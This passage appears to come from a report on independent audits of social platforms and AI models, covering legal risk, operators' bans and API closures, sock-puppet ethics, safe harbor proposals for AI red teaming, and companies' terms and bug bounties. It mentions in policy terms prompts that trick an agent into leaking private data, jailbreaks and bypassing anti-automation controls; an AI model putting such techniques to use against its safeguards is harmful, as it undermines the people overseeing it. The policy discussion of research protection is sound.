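The DSA doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data. The Act as passed contains no defence for research in the public interest. Security researchers have campaigned for one, but a defence limited to security research, as the US Justice Department's policy is, would not cover many audits.

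The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is closer to the DSA because it allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. Unlike Article 40 of the DSA, the Act doesn't itself give researchers a right to data, so what they can obtain depends on those regulations.

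## How do operators respond, and are their reasons good?

Operators have responded to outside audits by fixing the flaws the audits exposed, disputing the results, blocking accounts, closing the interfaces researchers used and threatening legal action. A fix can protect users, and a fair objection can improve later research. Blocks, closures and threats mainly make the next audit harder, so an operator needs a good reason for them.

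### Blocks, closures and bans

TikTok's tighter detection of automated accounts cut short the 2024 election audit less than a week after the vote. As a result, according to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers couldn't study whether the Republican skew continued after Donald Trump's victory. The timing alone doesn't show that TikTok was targeting researchers. Software that detects spammers' fake accounts will also detect sock puppets, because both are automated accounts with invented owners.

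Closing an interface affects many research teams at once. Audits of YouTube multiplied mainly because its API offered functions that made them possible, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025). YouTube no longer offers those functions. X replaced free access to its API with paid access in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Many journalists had relied on it, but its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers.

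These closures push researchers towards scraping and fake accounts, the methods operators object to most. A company has much less control over a scraper than over an API, through which it can limit what researchers collect, log their requests and cut off anyone who misuses the data.

Facebook put pressure on two research projects in 2021. It disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. It also complained that a browser extension run by AlgorithmWatch, which about 1,500 volunteers had installed to record their Instagram feeds, broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July because it feared a lawsuit it could not afford. Facebook denied having threatened to sue, and no court had decided whether the project was lawful.

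### Repairs and disputes

Some repairs protect users. For example, companies closed a privacy leak when they stopped sharing prompt caches between customers. Other repairs mainly protect the company, such as the API changes that OpenAI and Google made after the 2024 studies of model width. The companies had a legitimate interest in keeping their designs secret, but restricting log-probabilities limits some of the best evidence customers have of which model is answering. A company that does this could offer them another way to check.

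Operators also dispute findings, often by arguing that test accounts don't behave like real users. TikTok made a similar objection to Global Witness's election audit. Academic critics argue that recommendations partly reflect what users have chosen, so a study that ignores real behaviour can't show what the system itself promotes.

Researchers can test this objection with data from real users. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, comparing each person's ranked feed with a newest-first feed collected at the same time. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Studies with fake accounts had found a similar skew on Twitter and X, so unrealistic accounts probably don't fully explain their results.

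The real-user data also suggested a cause. Elon Musk's account reached 94 participants through the newest-first feed and 179 through the ranked one. Accounts gained visibility if Musk replied to them or shared their posts, or if they posted more agitating material. Once Efstratiou and colleagues allowed for these factors and for verification badges, the right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared. This is a correlation from one month on one platform, so it doesn't answer TikTok's objection about its own platform. But it shows how an operator could release data to help explain an audit's result instead of just dismissing the audit.

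### Do the operators' reasons hold up?

Privacy is the operators' strongest reason for restricting access. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz that also gathered information about quiz-takers' friends. After that, Facebook could reasonably decide that a university affiliation or a promise of good intentions was not enough protection.

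The strength of the privacy argument depends on what an audit collects. A sock puppet account with no friends reveals nobody's private messages. The Ad Observatory collected advertisements, which advertisers had paid Facebook to show to strangers. Facebook defended its ban by citing its privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The privacy argument was stronger against AlgorithmWatch's project, because an Instagram feed contains posts by people who had not volunteered for the project. But limiting what the extension could store would have addressed that problem without ending the research.

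Spam is a serious problem too, and its scale makes it hard to treat researchers individually. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day, for the first half of 2026. These totals don't show why the number rose or whether any of the accounts belonged to researchers. But nobody could check 63,000 accounts a day by hand to find out what each was for, and spammers would soon claim to be researchers if that were enough to avoid a ban. So automatic blocking is reasonable, but refusing to review a researcher's appeal afterwards is much harder to defend.

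Server load is a weak argument against most audits. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 Google searches over 40 days to study AI Overviews. At five trillion searches a year, Google would have handled about 550 billion in that time, so the audit added about one search for every ten million. Customers of a model API usually pay for each request anyway. The argument is stronger against very large collections, or when a small site has to serve many scrapers at once.

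AI companies also worry that other developers will use fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, avoiding part of the high cost of developing a model. However, an audit to identify a model only compares answers, and it typically needs a few hundred, far too few to train a competitive copy. A company could therefore forbid copying and restrict unusually large collections of answers while still letting customers check what they have bought. The difference between auditing and copying is less clear when an audit measures a model's internal design, as the width studies did, because a competitor might find that information useful.

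### Is it ethical to deceive a platform?

A sock puppet audit deceives the operator without its consent. Social scientists have traditionally defended such deception in audit studies by pointing out that a landlord asked for consent would know about the test and could behave well until it ended. The test also takes little from each landlord or employer, usually only the time to answer an enquiry, while discrimination can deny someone a home or a job.

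This defence covers only very important questions that researchers can't answer by honest means, because the small burdens add up and fall on people who did not agree to them. If employers spent one minute on each of the 83,000 fictitious applications in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the study took almost 1,400 hours of their time. Evidence of racial discrimination at large companies may justify that, but an answer to a trivial question would not.

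Platform audits can meet that standard. Whether TikTok leads 13-year-olds to pornography is clearly important, and TikTok might act differently if it knew which accounts were tests. Deceiving a large company also seems less serious than deceiving a small landlord. But these audits also affect people other than the operator.

Fake accounts put false information into a system that other people use. In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, the accounts could like posts and follow the people who wrote them. Some of those people may have believed they had gained a real reader, and the likes may have slightly affected what X showed to others. Advertisers may also have paid to reach fake accounts in Mosnar and colleagues' TikTok audit, where about a quarter of the recommendations were advertisements. Accounts that only watch do less damage but are less like real users. Researchers who make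 their accounts more realistic to answer the operators' objection therefore put more false data into the system.

An audit can also harm people whose posts it collects. Researchers who counted Grok's sexualised images had to store and examine pictures of people who hadn't consented to the images or the research. The large public benefit doesn't justify keeping every picture indefinitely or publishing examples that identify someone. Researchers should take the same care with other people's posts in the feeds that volunteers donate.

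### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Auditors of AI models need accounts, and the companies they study can close those accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases of researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images, and the lost subscriptions cost him hundreds of dollars.

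Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research and treat the work as authorised under anti-hacking law. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and restore any it had wrongly suspended.

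Both commitments matter, because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose the account the research depends on. Neither would protect malicious users, since both apply only to people who avoid harming others, respect their privacy and report what they find. A company also can't promise immunity from criminal law. In some countries, making a model produce certain images can be a crime, even to test its safeguards.

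The researchers reviewed the policies of seven developers. The table shows what they found in early 2024.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason when it blocks a request | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
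| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta also kept the discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by an audit could withdraw the protection. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the researchers say OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading an early draft of their proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates later signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

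The hard part of a technical safe harbor is distinguishing researchers from people who misuse a model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. They also sketch a system where researchers would register their names, account keys and plans in advance, so that the company could check the registration if it flags an account.

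Registering with the company would work for someone testing whether a model gives dangerous advice, but it would work poorly for an outside audit, because a dishonest company could identify the auditor's account and serve it the genuine model. A university could instead keep the registration confidential and vouch for the researcher only after the company suspended the account. That would preserve the test, but the company would have to trust the university.

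The proposed rules on disclosure raise a similar problem. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. This protects users when publication would help attackers. If auditors find that a company serves a cheaper model than it advertises, a delay mainly leaves customers paying for the wrong product. A delay would also make an audit of an election feed useless to voters.

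### What do AI companies' terms allow?

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid people to extract ChatGPT's answers automatically, bypass its limits or protective measures, or try to discover the "underlying components" of its models and systems. These terms apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A script that sent ChatGPT's website a thousand questions and saved the answers would almost certainly break the terms.

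OpenAI's API is designed for automated requests and has separate business terms. But testing a model through an API may not show what ordinary users experience. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, wanted to know whether chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of patient. Any difference might depend on a user's location, earlier conversations or other details that the chatbot's website uses and the API doesn't. Terms of service, request limits and bot detection restricted large tests of the websites. Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable method yet exists for auditing these products as patients use them.

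An OpenAI agreement for business customers also forbids reverse engineering "any aspect of the Services". OpenAI could argue that this covers work such as Gu and colleagues' inference about the design of its embedding model. The ban would be harder to apply to an auditor who only compares this month's answers with last month's, because that comparison reveals a change but not how the model works.

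Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create accounts automatically. It also forbids them to train a model on Claude's answers or deliberately bypass its safeguards without Anthropic's authorisation. It doesn't forbid asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers. The rule on multiple accounts concerns people who use them to avoid detection, get round safeguards or coordinate abuse, so it probably doesn't cover a researcher who openly uses two accounts to test whether they share a cache. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the latest revision took effect on 12 November 2026.

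Anthropic's policy could also affect audits of other companies. It forbids using Claude to get around other platforms' terms or to run fake personas that mislead people. Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o operate sock puppets on X, and a researcher who did the same with Claude might break Anthropic's rules as well as X's. The policy exempts some security research but has no general exception for academic research.

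Other companies leave researchers to interpret broader rules. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included bypassing safeguards. Google's rules were spread over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied to a given product. OpenAI required approval for uses related to national security, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it.

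Davidson and colleagues studied the companies' rules but did not measure how often they are enforced. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. A researcher may therefore break a rule for years without consequences, but the company can still invoke it after an unwelcome finding. To reduce this uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

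### What had changed by late 2026?

The bug bounty platform HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, has turned part of the safe harbor proposal into a standard text. HackerOne (2026) announced it on 20 January. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts their work from conflicting terms of service. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the framework is voluntary and that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles.

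This is close to the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't mention account suspensions. It also covers only research that is reported to the company and meant mainly to make an AI system or its users safer. A test for dangerous medical advice clearly qualifies, but a test for model substitution might not, because the text refers to flaws, vulnerabilities and "unintended" outcomes, and a company may substitute a cheaper model on purpose.

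OpenAI widened the range of problems it pays people to report in March 2026, when it launched a safety bug bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers, for example, text that reliably tricks an AI agent into leaking a user's private information. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them. The bounty also covers ways around OpenAI's anti-automation controls, so a researcher could earn a reward for reporting one, but the announcement doesn't give permission to use it for an audit. A separate OpenAI policy on security vulnerabilities also excludes unsafe model behaviour and directs researchers to other channels.

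Researcher programmes mostly provide money or invitations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an OpenAI programme that gives safety researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. That could pay for many small audits, since Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar testing each endpoint with one set of prompts. But researchers who use the credits must still follow the standard usage policies. OpenAI also selects outside testers for a network and assigns them to projects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year.

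Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat an evaluator's independence as depending partly on the terms of such support, including time limits, renewal and publication requirements. A researcher who will need more credits has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks them to change a finding. This is a particular problem for anyone monitoring a service over several years. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be able to choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without the company's approval.

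In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the commitment and warns that the companies still control the terms of access. These evaluators may see models before release and learn things no outsider could. But the company knows who they are, so their work can't replace unannounced tests of what ordinary customers receive.

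Companies could protect those tests without waiting for new laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. A company could promise both protections in its contract with customers, and also promise not to retaliate against researchers for critical findings.
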